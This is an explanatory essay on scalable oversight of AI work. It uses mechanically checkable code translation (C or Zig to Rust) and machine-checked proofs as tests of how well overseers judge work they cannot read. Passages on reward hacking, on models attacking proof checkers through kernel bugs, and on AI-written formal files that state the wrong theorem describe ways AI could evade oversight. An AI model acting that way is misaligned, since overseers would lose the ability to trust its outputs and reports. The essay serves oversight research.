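# Equivalence-checkable tasks as tests of how well people can oversee superhuman AI work

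## The problem of judging AI work that people cannot check

Suppose an AI model translates a 10,000-line program from C into Rust. C is an old programming language in which a small mistake can corrupt a computer's memory and open a security hole. Rust is a newer language whose compiler rejects many mistakes of that kind. The translation should do exactly what the original did. A reviewer has to accept or reject it but cannot follow every line, because the two programs together are more than one person can hold in mind. A computer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, and sometimes it can prove that the outputs will always match. If the reviewer decides before seeing the computer's result, that result shows whether the decision was right, and results from many translations show how often the reviewer is right. AI safety researchers hope to learn from this how well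 people could judge AI work for which no such automatic check exists.

Engineers now routinely do translations like this one, and far larger ones. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a port that came to 800,000 lines of Rust, a job that "wasn't affordable before agents".

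*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) clearly illustrates the reviewer's position. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model that wrote much of the new code. In eleven days the model translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, and the rewrite added about a million lines. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner asks how anyone can review a rewrite like this. The code was checked partly with a test suite of more than a million assertions and partly by other copies of the model. At least two copies reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code and were told to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner checked that these copies were catching real discrepancies and read a lot of the code side by side with the original.

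The Rust version of Bun passed every test on every platform but still had 19 known regressions (things that had stopped working), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig checked an assumption by calling a function that also added a file to a record Bun's development server relies on. The Rust line looks almost identical, but the compiler removes the check, including the function call, from release builds. In the version users run, the file was therefore no longer added, and no error appeared. A reviewer who read both lines carefully would still have missed this without knowing that the Rust compiler removes this kind of check.

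### From code to research and plans

Faulty code tends to break something eventually, and then someone can trace the fault. But mistaken research, or a plan with a bad assumption, may show no sign of error for years.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, examines this problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing AI the research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate. Conceptual research is harder to hand over because evaluating it comes down to people thinking about it, which Carlsmith calls "a comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation". Researchers at Anthropic made a similar distinction when they chose what to automate. They started with failures such as deception, for which public benchmarks exist, and they count the study of oversight among the tasks that are hard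 to supervise. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as more everyday examples of work without a known right answer.

The same gap affects how developers train models. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to training on tasks that a machine can score, such as mathematics with a numerical answer or code with automated tests. As models take on a wider range of work, automatic scores capture less of what matters, and people have to judge the rest.

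Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

### Terms

The *overseer* is the person or weaker model that must judge a stronger model's output. In the translation case, this is the reviewer. Experimenters often use a weaker model as the overseer. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains that the weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for the much more capable systems that humans may one day have to oversee. Developers may also use weaker models as overseers in practice, since they could easily have last year's model judge the next one during training.

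An *oversight method* is a procedure for helping the overseer judge correctly. One such method is critique, which the fault-finding copies in the Bun project used. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model argues for an answer and another argues against it or criticises it before a judge, who is the overseer. A judge who could not find a flaw alone may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. In *consultancy*, the comparison condition for debate, a single model argues for an answer and, in the version that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes, responds to the judge's questions. Experimenters often assign this model the wrong answer half the time, so that a judge who always defers to it will do no better than chance on a two-way choice.

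A *checkable task* is one whose outputs a machine can mark right or wrong, to a stated degree of certainty. For translated programs the standard is *equivalence*, which means that the two programs give the same observable behaviour on every permitted input. The degree of certainty matters because checks differ in strength. Bun's million assertions missed 19 faults, so passing them was good but not conclusive evidence of equivalence. An *uncheckable task* is one for which no mechanical check and no reliable expert verdict exists. Plenty of ordinary work is neither, such as medical advice, which a good doctor can judge but a machine cannot.

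The *verdict* is the right-or-wrong result of the mechanical check. A *withheld verdict* is one that the experimenters hide from the overseer, keep out of training, and use only to score the overseer. If the overseer could see the verdict, they would not need to judge the work themselves, and the experiment would not measure how well they can judge it.

In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs earns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model towards outputs that earn more. *Verifier-based training* is reinforcement learning in which a mechanical check determines the reward. It is usually abbreviated RLVR, for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed instead of doing the task. When an overseer supplies the reward, the model can exploit the overseer's misjudgments. Kenton and colleagues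 list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that tend to earn too much reward.

In their experiment, they trained a model on mathematics problems and let a weaker model, acting as judge, decide the reward. They had the correct answers but withheld them from training, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward. This let them imitate a situation in which no answers exist, while still seeing when the judge's approval no longer matched the correct answers.

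### Where the idea came from

Experimenters cannot directly measure how well people judge superhuman work, because they would need to know which pieces of that work are right, and nobody can tell. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues faced a second difficulty. No system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, so oversight methods for such systems were "often both unnecessary and cumbersome". This second difficulty has shrunk a good deal if one engineer and a model can do in eleven days what Sumner estimates would have taken three engineers a year, but the first has not shrunk.

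In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed getting around this problem by picking a task at which an existing model is better than most people but worse than experts. The design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliably good work out of the model by any technique they like, under the artificial rule that they may not get help from the experts or use anything the experts have already written. The experts' only role is to score the result at the end. The term now covers any experiment in which a weak overseer supervises a more capable model and the results are scored against a better source of truth.

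Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with much outdated and mistaken material. People with no medical training must try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. Another of Cotra's examples is closer to the translated program: people who cannot write code try to bring a coding model up to the standard it reaches with feedback from expert software engineers.

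Keeping non-experts from asking an available doctor for medical advice makes sense only as a rehearsal for when no doctor could check the answer. Bowman and colleagues describe this work as an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they are convinced that the model is doing the task properly, and then experts check whether they are right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the process. The goal is a method that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt without outside correction, because no one will be able to provide that correction once models outperform the best experts.

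Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their own trial, in which people answered exam and reading questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it. No experts took part; the questions were multiple-choice and were scored against stored answers. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that, without experts, an experiment cannot show as precisely how well the model could have performed under the best available supervision, so it is harder to tell how far a given method falls short.

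### Experts, known answers and mechanical checks

Replacing the experts with stored answers changed the source of truth, and most of what an oversight experiment can show depends on that source.

Experts can judge the widest range of tasks, including advice, essays and designs, and can explain what is wrong with the work. However, they are slow and expensive, and they can disagree with each other. A more fundamental limit is that sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model at the task. Once the model surpasses them, their scores can no longer serve as a standard for measuring anyone's performance.

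Known answers take almost no effort to use, but someone had to work out each one, so they cover only solved questions. They can also contain mistakes. Bowman and colleagues repeatedly found formatting errors in one of their two question sets, a widely used collection of exam questions, and its maintainers had to correct the most systematic ones. Even a correct known answer usually lets people check less than they would like. Kenton and colleagues had their judge assess only the final answer to each mathematics problem, so a correct number at the end of a bad argument counted as correct.

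A mechanical check of equivalence needs no stored answer, because the original program serves as the standard. Any program that a machine can run can therefore become a new test item. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using AI models to translate part of the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. From the start, the old and new versions had to produce identical output, byte for byte, so nobody had to decide beforehand what good Rust would look like. They did so with no regressions across 52,898 tests from a standard suite and 12,461 of the project's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in step, comparing their output on every piece of JavaScript they ran.

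Checking equivalence by computer has several advantages for an experimenter. It uses computer time instead of an expert's afternoon. It is repeatable, so one research group can rerun another's scoring or apply the same check to the thousands of outputs a model produces during training. Most importantly, it doesn't depend on a human being able to judge the output. If a translated program is too long or too strange for any living programmer to assess, a computer can still compare it with the original in the same way. Expert scoring fails in these cases, which are also where oversight becomes hard.

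The tasks that most need oversight have no original to compare against, so the measurements apply to them only by inference. On checkable tasks, the withheld verdicts show how often an overseer using a given oversight method tells right outputs from wrong ones. The inference is that the same kind of overseer, using the same method, will be about as reliable on uncheckable tasks, where no verdict will reveal the mistakes.

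## How a machine decides whether two programs do the same thing

Before a machine can compare two programs, people have to define what counts as the same behaviour. The C function below returns the magnitude of a whole number (its distance from zero). It takes a signed 32-bit integer, which can be any whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and returns an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can be any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295.

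```c
uint32_t magnitude(int32_t x) {
    return x < 0 ? -(uint32_t)x : (uint32_t)x;
}
```

Suppose a model translates it into Rust like this:

```rust
fn magnitude(x: i32) -> u32 {
    x.saturating_abs() as u32
}
```

The library function `saturating_abs` computes the absolute value but keeps the result in the signed type. The signed range has one more negative number than positive, so the magnitude of the minimum integer is, as Rust's *Primitive Type i32* puts it, "too large to represent in the type". The code in Docs.rs' *standback 0.3.0*, a copy of the function for older compilers, shows that in this case the function returns the largest number that does fit. For the input −2,147,483,648, the C function returns 2,147,483,648 and the Rust function returns 2,147,483,647. They agree on the other 4,294,967,295 inputs.

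The mistake is easy to make. In the forum thread *Why i32::abs from stdlib so strange function?*, a programmer complains that Rust's absolute-value functions return signed numbers when unsigned ones would be more natural. One reply suggests converting the input to a 64-bit integer first, which would make the translation above correct.

### Inputs, behaviour and undefined behaviour

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, also called VERT, that uses a language model to translate programs into Rust and then checks the result. The paper defines two functions as equivalent if, for every input, neither crashes and both return the same output. By this definition, the two magnitude functions are not equivalent. The definition works well for functions that take and return numbers, but larger programs need a more careful one.

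Requiring two programs to agree on every input can be too strict. A C function that works on an array usually takes the array's length as a separate argument, and nobody expects it to work if the length is wrong. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that proves translations correct, and compares it with VERT on the same programs. VERT reported a difference in 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct. In 65 of these, VERT had used inputs the function was not meant to handle, such as an array with the wrong length. R2C2 lets the user narrow the permitted inputs, for instance to nonnegative integers or to lists with at least one item. This choice can decide the verdict. For example, the two magnitude functions are equivalent on nonnegative integers.

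Someone also has to choose which behaviour to compare, since a program can change memory, write files or run forever as well as return a value. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. For CompCert, observable behaviour means whether the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" (performs an undefined operation that could crash it), plus the full sequence of its inputs and outputs.

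A check can miss faults if it compares too few of the programs' outputs. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) gives the example of a C function that decodes one character of text, returning its length in bytes and storing the character in a separate variable. On the invalid bytes C2 and 41 (in hexadecimal), the original stores C2, but a model's translation stored 02. The library's own tests miss this because on invalid text they check only the returned value. A check can also raise false alarms by comparing values that don't matter, such as returned memory addresses, which usually differ between two correct programs.

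C also leaves some behaviour undefined. If negating a signed integer gives a result outside the range, the C standard sets no requirement on what the program does next, and compilers exploit this freedom to produce faster code. The original then has no particular behaviour for a translation to match. Researchers therefore use a one-way relation called refinement: everything the translation does must be something the original was allowed to do. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define it by three cases for each input:

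- If the original triggers undefined behaviour outright, the translation may do anything.
- If the original returns an ill-defined value, which does no harm until something depends on it, the translation may return any value but must not trigger undefined behaviour itself.
- If the original returns a well-defined value, the translation must return the same value, again without triggering undefined behaviour.

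Where the original has no undefined behaviour, refinement amounts to equivalence.

Undefined behaviour can reverse the verdict on the magnitude functions. The C version above converts x to an unsigned number and then negates it, which C defines for every x. If the programmer had instead negated x first and converted afterwards, negating the minimum integer would overflow. The original would then have no defined result for that input, so the Rust version would be a correct translation, even though the compiled C program would usually still return 2,147,483,648. VERT's mistaken reports include 32 of this general kind, in which it required identical outputs where refinement allows a difference.

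### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Leroy notes that equivalence is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program P, we can write a function A that takes a whole number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. We can also write a function B that always returns 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when P never stops, so an algorithm that decided equivalence for all programs would also decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. Trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal a difference between A and B if there is one, but no number of matching results will prove that they are equivalent.

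This argument works only if n can grow without limit. The magnitude functions accept only 4,294,967,296 inputs and always finish, so a computer can try them all. At a hundred million inputs a second, that takes about 43 seconds. A function of two such integers would take about 5,800 years at the same speed, so trying every input can be impractical even when equivalence is decidable. Equivalence is also decidable for code without loops that works on numbers of a fixed size, and a solver can often decide it without trying each input. Any program on a real computer has a finite number of possible states, but that number is far too large to make checking equivalence practical.

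A practical checker will therefore sometimes fail to reach an answer. Leroy recommends that it reject any translation it cannot establish as correct. This is safe for a compiler but would mislead an experimenter scoring an overseer, because a rejection might mean only that the checker ran out of time. Liao and colleagues' tool avoids this problem by searching for a proof and a counterexample in parallel and leaving the case unresolved if it finds neither.

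### Testing

The simplest check is a set of example tests, in which someone picks inputs and compares the programs' results. A pass guarantees only that the programs agree on those inputs, so its value depends on who picked them. The magnitude functions would pass tests on 5, −5 and 0, but a programmer who routinely tests both ends of the range would try the minimum integer and find the fault.

Differential testing runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Since the original program supplies the right answers, a machine can generate millions of test inputs at random. If each random input has a probability p of exposing a fault, then n independent inputs expose it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the magnitude functions, p is 1 in 4,294,967,296, so a million random inputs have about a one in 4,300 chance of finding the fault. A 95% chance would require about 13 billion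 random inputs, about three times the number of possible inputs.

A run of passes does support a statistical guarantee. If two programs differ on a share p of inputs, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p shows that n passes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a million passes, that bound is three in a million. The magnitude functions meet it, but they would also meet it if they differed on 12,000 inputs. *CINDER*, a framework for checking AI translations from C to Rust, reports its pass rates with exact confidence intervals, which also cover runs with some failures.

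The 3/n bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Some programs use the minimum integer to mark missing data, and their users might encounter the fault every day. An attacker who knew about the fault could trigger it every time.

Random testing is much more effective against less rare faults. Leroy (2014), in *Compiler verification*, quotes a team that spent two and a half years testing compilers with randomly generated C programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

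Fuzzing uses earlier runs to guide its choice of inputs. A fuzzer randomly changes earlier inputs and keeps the new ones that make the program run code it had not run before. Many fuzzers also try boundary values such as the minimum integer, so these would probably find the magnitude fault quickly. Bai and Palit point out that finding the text decoder's fault requires knowledge of how the encoding works, which ordinary fuzzers lack. As with random testing, a pass guarantees agreement only on the inputs tried. Fuzzing may find more faults than random testing, but it is harder to say how much confidence a pass deserves. The 3/n bound does not apply, because a fuzzer's inputs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

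### Solvers and bounded checks

Symbolic execution runs a program with a symbol, x, in place of an actual number. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for taking each one, which gives a formula for the output along every path. The tool then calls a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. If f is the original program and g is its translation, the solver looks for an x where f(x) differs from g(x).

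Both magnitude functions return x when x is zero or more, and −x when x is negative but above the minimum. When x is the minimum, one returns 2,147,483,648 and the other 2,147,483,647, so the solver returns that x as a counterexample, typically in a fraction of a second. If the programmer then corrects the Rust version, the solver reports that no counterexample exists among all 4,294,967,296 inputs. The formulas must treat numbers as the machine does, so *CINDER* uses fixed-width numbers to make its results reflect real overflow. A tool that treated x as a whole number with no upper limit could miss the magnitude fault.

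A pass guarantees equivalence for all inputs of the sizes modelled if the tool explored every path and the solver finished. Loops multiply the number of paths, and arithmetic such as division makes the formulas much harder to solve. Liao and colleagues tried Alive2, a leading solver-based checker for compiler optimisations, on 30 correct changes to loop-free code. It confirmed 20 and ran out of time on the other 10. Kim and colleagues found that Bai and Palit's symbolic tool sometimes ran out of time and then compared incomplete formulas, so its users need to know whether a run finished.

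Bounded model checking handles loops by unrolling them, which means writing out the body of each loop k times. The tool then turns the result into one formula and passes it to a solver. *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* (2018) describes the bound k as both making the method decidable and limiting it. A pass guarantees that the programs agree on every execution in which no loop runs more than k times.

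The magnitude functions contain no loop, so a check with any bound covers them completely. But suppose a larger program applies the function to every item in a list, and the translation counts the items with an 8-bit number, which cannot go above 255. Kim and colleagues let VERT unroll loops up to 14 times. A check with that bound would catch the minimum-integer fault, which a one-item list can reveal, but would miss the counting fault, which appears only in lists of at least 256 items.

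Yang and colleagues distinguish this kind of bounded verification from full verification, in which the checker also proves that no loop can run past the bound. This proof is possible for a loop that always runs ten times, but not for a loop over a list of any length, because the list can always be longer than the bound.

### Proof

A mathematical proof can cover loops of any length without working through every round. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with a function that reports whether a list contains a duplicate. The C and Rust versions both copy the list, sort the copy and compare neighbouring items. The proof relies on a condition that holds at the start of every round: both copies contain the same sorted list, and both programs are about to compare the same two neighbours. In each round, either both programs stop with the same answer or both continue with the condition still true,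 so they agree however long the list is. A proof assistant, in this case Rocq, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, which here was an AI agent.

A pass guarantees correctness on every permitted input, under the theorem's definitions. It can also cover every size of integer. Liao and colleagues use Lean, another proof assistant, to prove statements in which the number of bits is a variable, w. One could similarly prove that a corrected magnitude function works at every width, and that the `saturating_abs` version always fails at exactly one input, −2^(w−1).

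Proof attempts can also expose faults that ordinary testing would almost never reach. R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct and found three genuine faults. One appears only when a text has more than four billion characters. The C program stores the text's length in a 32-bit integer, so a length of 4,294,967,299 is stored as 3, and the program processes three characters and carries on. The Rust version computes the same wrong length but then goes through the whole text and crashes.

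Random testing of the CompCert compiler gives independent evidence that proof prevents faults in practice. Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024) quotes the result. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found no wrong code from the version under development in early 2011. Every other compiler they had tested had produced some.

### What a correct verdict leaves out

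A translation can be equivalent to the original and still be bad, because it reproduces the original's faults. If the C magnitude function had returned the wrong answer for −7, a faithful translation would do the same, and the checker would reject a translation that fixed the mistake.

Equivalent code can also be unreadable. Yang and colleagues produce their standard of comparison by compiling the original program into a low-level format called WebAssembly and converting that into Rust by fixed rules. The result is equivalent by construction, but it looks like assembly code and is hard to maintain. A machine can check some aspects of structure separately. For example, *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (Eniser, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2023) tests whether a translation has as many loops as the original.

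None of the definitions above covers speed, so a translation that takes an hour where the original took a second can still pass. A translation can also pass if its side effects differ in ways the definition leaves out. R2C2's model of file operations, for instance, omits the way C programs hold data in a buffer before writing it, so a proof does not rule out faults in that buffering.

People sometimes disagree about what the specification, the precise statement of what a program must do, should require. Two of the three faults that Kim and colleagues found arise when a program requests memory and none is available. The C program receives a null pointer and carries on, while the Rust program stops. Kim and colleagues count this as a fault but accept that others might not, because such failures are rare and the Rust code follows the usual style. R2C2 also relies on an AI agent to match the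 C program's arguments to the Rust program's. That matching helps determine what the theorem states, and Rocq checks only whether the theorem follows.

The checker may have bugs. In 23 of VERT's 120 mistaken reports, the tool had changed a program's behaviour while preparing it for comparison, for example by replacing 64-bit fractional numbers with less precise 32-bit ones. R2C2 has a smaller but still substantial core to trust. It compares the programs after compilers have turned both into LLVM IR, an intermediate language. Its users must trust the software that reads in the programs, the formal model of LLVM IR, models of about a hundred library functions, and Rocq. They must also trust the compilers if they want the result to apply to the original source code.

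A verdict of "different" can be less reliable than a proof of correctness. R2C2 reported 26 differences, but Kim and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 23 were false alarms. In those cases, the compiler had given a definite meaning to something that C leaves undefined. In an oversight experiment, each false alarm would count against an overseer who had rightly accepted the translation.

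### Formal checks as a general means of oversight

People might be able to oversee much more AI work if a proof assistant can check an AI's code without anyone having to trust the AI. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* makes this case and credits the name "scalable formal oversight" to Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono. It starts from the premise that useful AI systems may arrive before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy. Formal checks do not depend on which model did the work. Where people can express a safety requirement formally, the check is as reliable as the formal method, which the essay contrasts with relying on another language model's judgment. Formal methods used to demand too much expert labour for most projects, but AI now makes proofs much easier to produce. *Intent Formalization* (2026) adds that many developers accept AI-written code with little or no review,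 and argues that formal specifications are then the only scalable way to check that the code does what they intended.

The essay on formal oversight admits several weaknesses in this approach. Code can satisfy every stated requirement and still cause harm that nobody thought to rule out. Many important tasks don't involve code. A capable model might also attack the checker. The essay's author and a colleague have been looking for flaws in Lean that would allow a proof of a false statement. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so one such flaw could let any program pass. This would matter most if developers used the checker's verdict to train the model.

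The author regards specification as the root problem. Writing a good specification is very difficult even for experts, and the author doubts that formal oversight can work until that gets easier. A commenter objects that better tools would only move the problem, because formalisation splits one hard question into two: whether the program meets the specification, and whether the specification captures what matters in the world. A machine can answer the first, but the second still takes judgment that no proof can replace. The author agreed.

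*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes the same shift, in which the bottleneck becomes turning an informal request into the right specification as AI agents get better at writing code and proofs. Checking whether a specification matches the request is also hard. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, the proofs establish properties of the specification, but an AI wrote the code and nobody proved that the code meets the specification.

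Having people judge a specification instead of the program can still help a great deal, because the specification may be far shorter. Kim and colleagues specify sorting by requiring that the output be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. A person can assess these requirements without understanding any sorting algorithm. But it is easy to leave out a requirement, and the omission can be serious. Without the requirement to keep the same items, a program that replaced every item with zero would pass.

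Translating a program avoids most of the difficulty of writing a specification, because the original program is the specification. People only have to choose which inputs and behaviour to compare. For a research plan, someone would have to write down formally what makes the plan good. If a model wrote that specification, a person would still have to judge whether it was right.

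## AI translations and proofs that machines have checked

### Translations that pass their tests

Earlier studies had found that language models translate code less reliably once it runs past about 100 lines. To address this, Zhang, David and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models*, built Oxidizer, which translates whole projects into Rust from Go, a language common in server software. Oxidizer splits a project into small pieces, such as single functions, and has a model translate each one after those it depends on. It also runs the original project's unit tests, which exercise individual functions, and records each function's inputs and outputs. A translated function counts as validated if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs.

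Small differences between the languages cause many of the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give a simplified example from software that validates bank transactions. The Go function checks that a list exists and then searches it for a special number. In Go a list can be missing, but the model used a Rust type that always contains a list, so the original check no longer made sense. The model replaced it with a test that every item was nonzero. Given a list of the right length that contains both a zero and the special number, the Go function returns true and the translation returns false. Oxidizer catches many such mistakes early by checking that each Rust type can hold every value it recorded for the original Go code, including a missing list.

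Across eight open-source projects, the largest with 9,700 lines and 780 functions, Oxidizer validated an average of 73% of functions, ranging from 63% to 86%. An unvalidated function may still be correct, because the check needs a unit test that runs the function. One rival system's validation rate was 25.8% for all functions but 45.9% for those the unit tests ran.

A validated function may also go wrong on inputs that the tests never tried. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how often translations that pass one set of tests fail another. The researchers gave six command-line C programs, averaging 424 lines, to an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent had to write Rust versions that passed 15 handwritten tests per program. The researchers then ran at least 60 tests per program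 that the agent had never seen. The translations passed 89.2% of these hidden tests, and 94.7% when the agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model.

Li and colleagues' own system, ACToR, adds a second agent that looks for inputs on which the two programs differ. This agent reads both versions, tries inputs by hand and writes a fuzzer suited to the program. ACToR keeps a proposed test only if the C program runs successfully on it and the Rust output does not match. The translating agent then revises its code to pass both the new and old tests. After ten rounds of three new tests each, Sonnet's translations passed 98.2% of the hidden tests, though the average over three runs was 97.0%. Ten more rounds added only 1.4 percentage points and roughly doubled the cost.

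The choice of tests turned out to matter more than how much of the code they run. Li and colleagues compared ACToR with an agent that wrote tests only to run as many lines of the C program as possible, using 57 Unix utilities, such as the programs that list and copy files. Translations developed with the line-covering tests passed 58.4% of ACToR's tests, while ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the line-covering tests. The low pass rate exaggerates how often a user would meet a fault, because ACToR's agent had picked tests that exposed mismatches in its own drafts. Still, developers relying on the line-covering tests would have had little warning of the faults, because a translation usually passes almost all the tests used to develop it.

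A large test suite narrows this gap but does not close it, as the regressions in the Rust version of Bun showed. Some software is also harder to test this way. ACToR handles only standalone command-line programs that behave the same on every run. It excludes libraries because their interfaces differ so much between languages that Li and colleagues had no precise definition of equivalence for them.

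### Behaviour and style

Teams that move to Rust usually want code that works and that their programmers can maintain. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses these aims in separate steps. A model first writes Rust that preserves the C program's behaviour, without much regard for style, and then rewrites it in idiomatic Rust, the style that experienced Rust programmers use. The tool translates one function at a time and links the new Rust functions to the remaining C code, so it can test the whole program at every stage.

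On 50 samples from CRust-Bench, a collection of C projects for testing translators, the tool's average success rate was 85% for the unidiomatic versions and 52% for the idiomatic ones. It also translated libogg, a library for the Ogg media format, succeeding on all of the code at the unidiomatic stage and on up to 78% at the idiomatic stage.

Translation suits oversight research partly because a single output can be assessed both on its behaviour, which a machine can compare with the original's, and on its clarity and ease of change, which take judgement. Experimenters can withhold the machine's verdict on behaviour and score an overseer against it. Zhou and colleagues count warnings from Clippy, a program that flags departures from good Rust style, and report up to seven times fewer. This count is useful, but code can satisfy Clippy and still have misleading names or a confusing structure.

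An experimenter could therefore ask the same overseer to judge both the behaviour and the style of one translation, and see whether help that improves judgements of behaviour also improves judgements of style. Experienced Rust programmers would have to supply the standard for style, so style isn't strictly uncheckable, but it is closer than behaviour to the work that worries oversight researchers.

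In the SACTOR results, the idiomatic translations look better but fail more often, so an overseer who takes tidy code as a sign of correct code could easily accept wrong translations. Tidy code is also easier to follow, though, which should help an overseer who traces what it does. Finding out which effect is larger would take an experiment that withholds the verdict from overseers.

### A proof too long to read

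On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the line in the complex plane with real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. A mathematician reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

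The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons, most of which rest on mechanical checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, which contains the raw proof. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted this file. The file cannot run as a program, so malicious code hidden in the original source could not have interfered with these checks.

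Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms need checking because Lean lets an author declare new ones without proof, so the code would still compile if the hardest step were declared as an axiom. Sutherland, who is at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding tool built on Anthropic's own models. The runs by other people therefore add assurance.

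Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. A short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, the small component that must approve every proof, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid the hard work of writing a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Even so, Breitner built con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. It comes with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

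These checkers cannot verify that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Someone might define the zeta function wrongly and prove something true but unimportant about a different function. The formal statement used here is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. The community put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. People therefore had to judge only one short statement and the definitions behind it, while machines could check the 17 million lines.

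Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI released machine-checked files for some of its AI-written mathematics papers, and that about 38 of 290 did not state the theorem the paper claimed. A checker would still accept such a file, because the proof is valid for the statement the file contains.

The certification established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians still had to work out why. The Lean community looks forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas.

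Mathematicians were in a better position with an earlier proof of similar size, because they already had a readable argument for the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved this in 1995, in 129 pages that took other mathematicians months to verify.

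### Proofs that software does not crash

A proof of the right statement fully answers a mathematician who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but a proof about software usually covers only part of what its users want. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents them as evidence that AI can now do verification work that used to take experts years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

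For each library, programmers had already written short test programs that pass an input to some of the library's functions, and these fuzzers search for inputs that make the programs crash. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved, in the proof assistant Rocq, that no input of up to 64 MB causes a failure.

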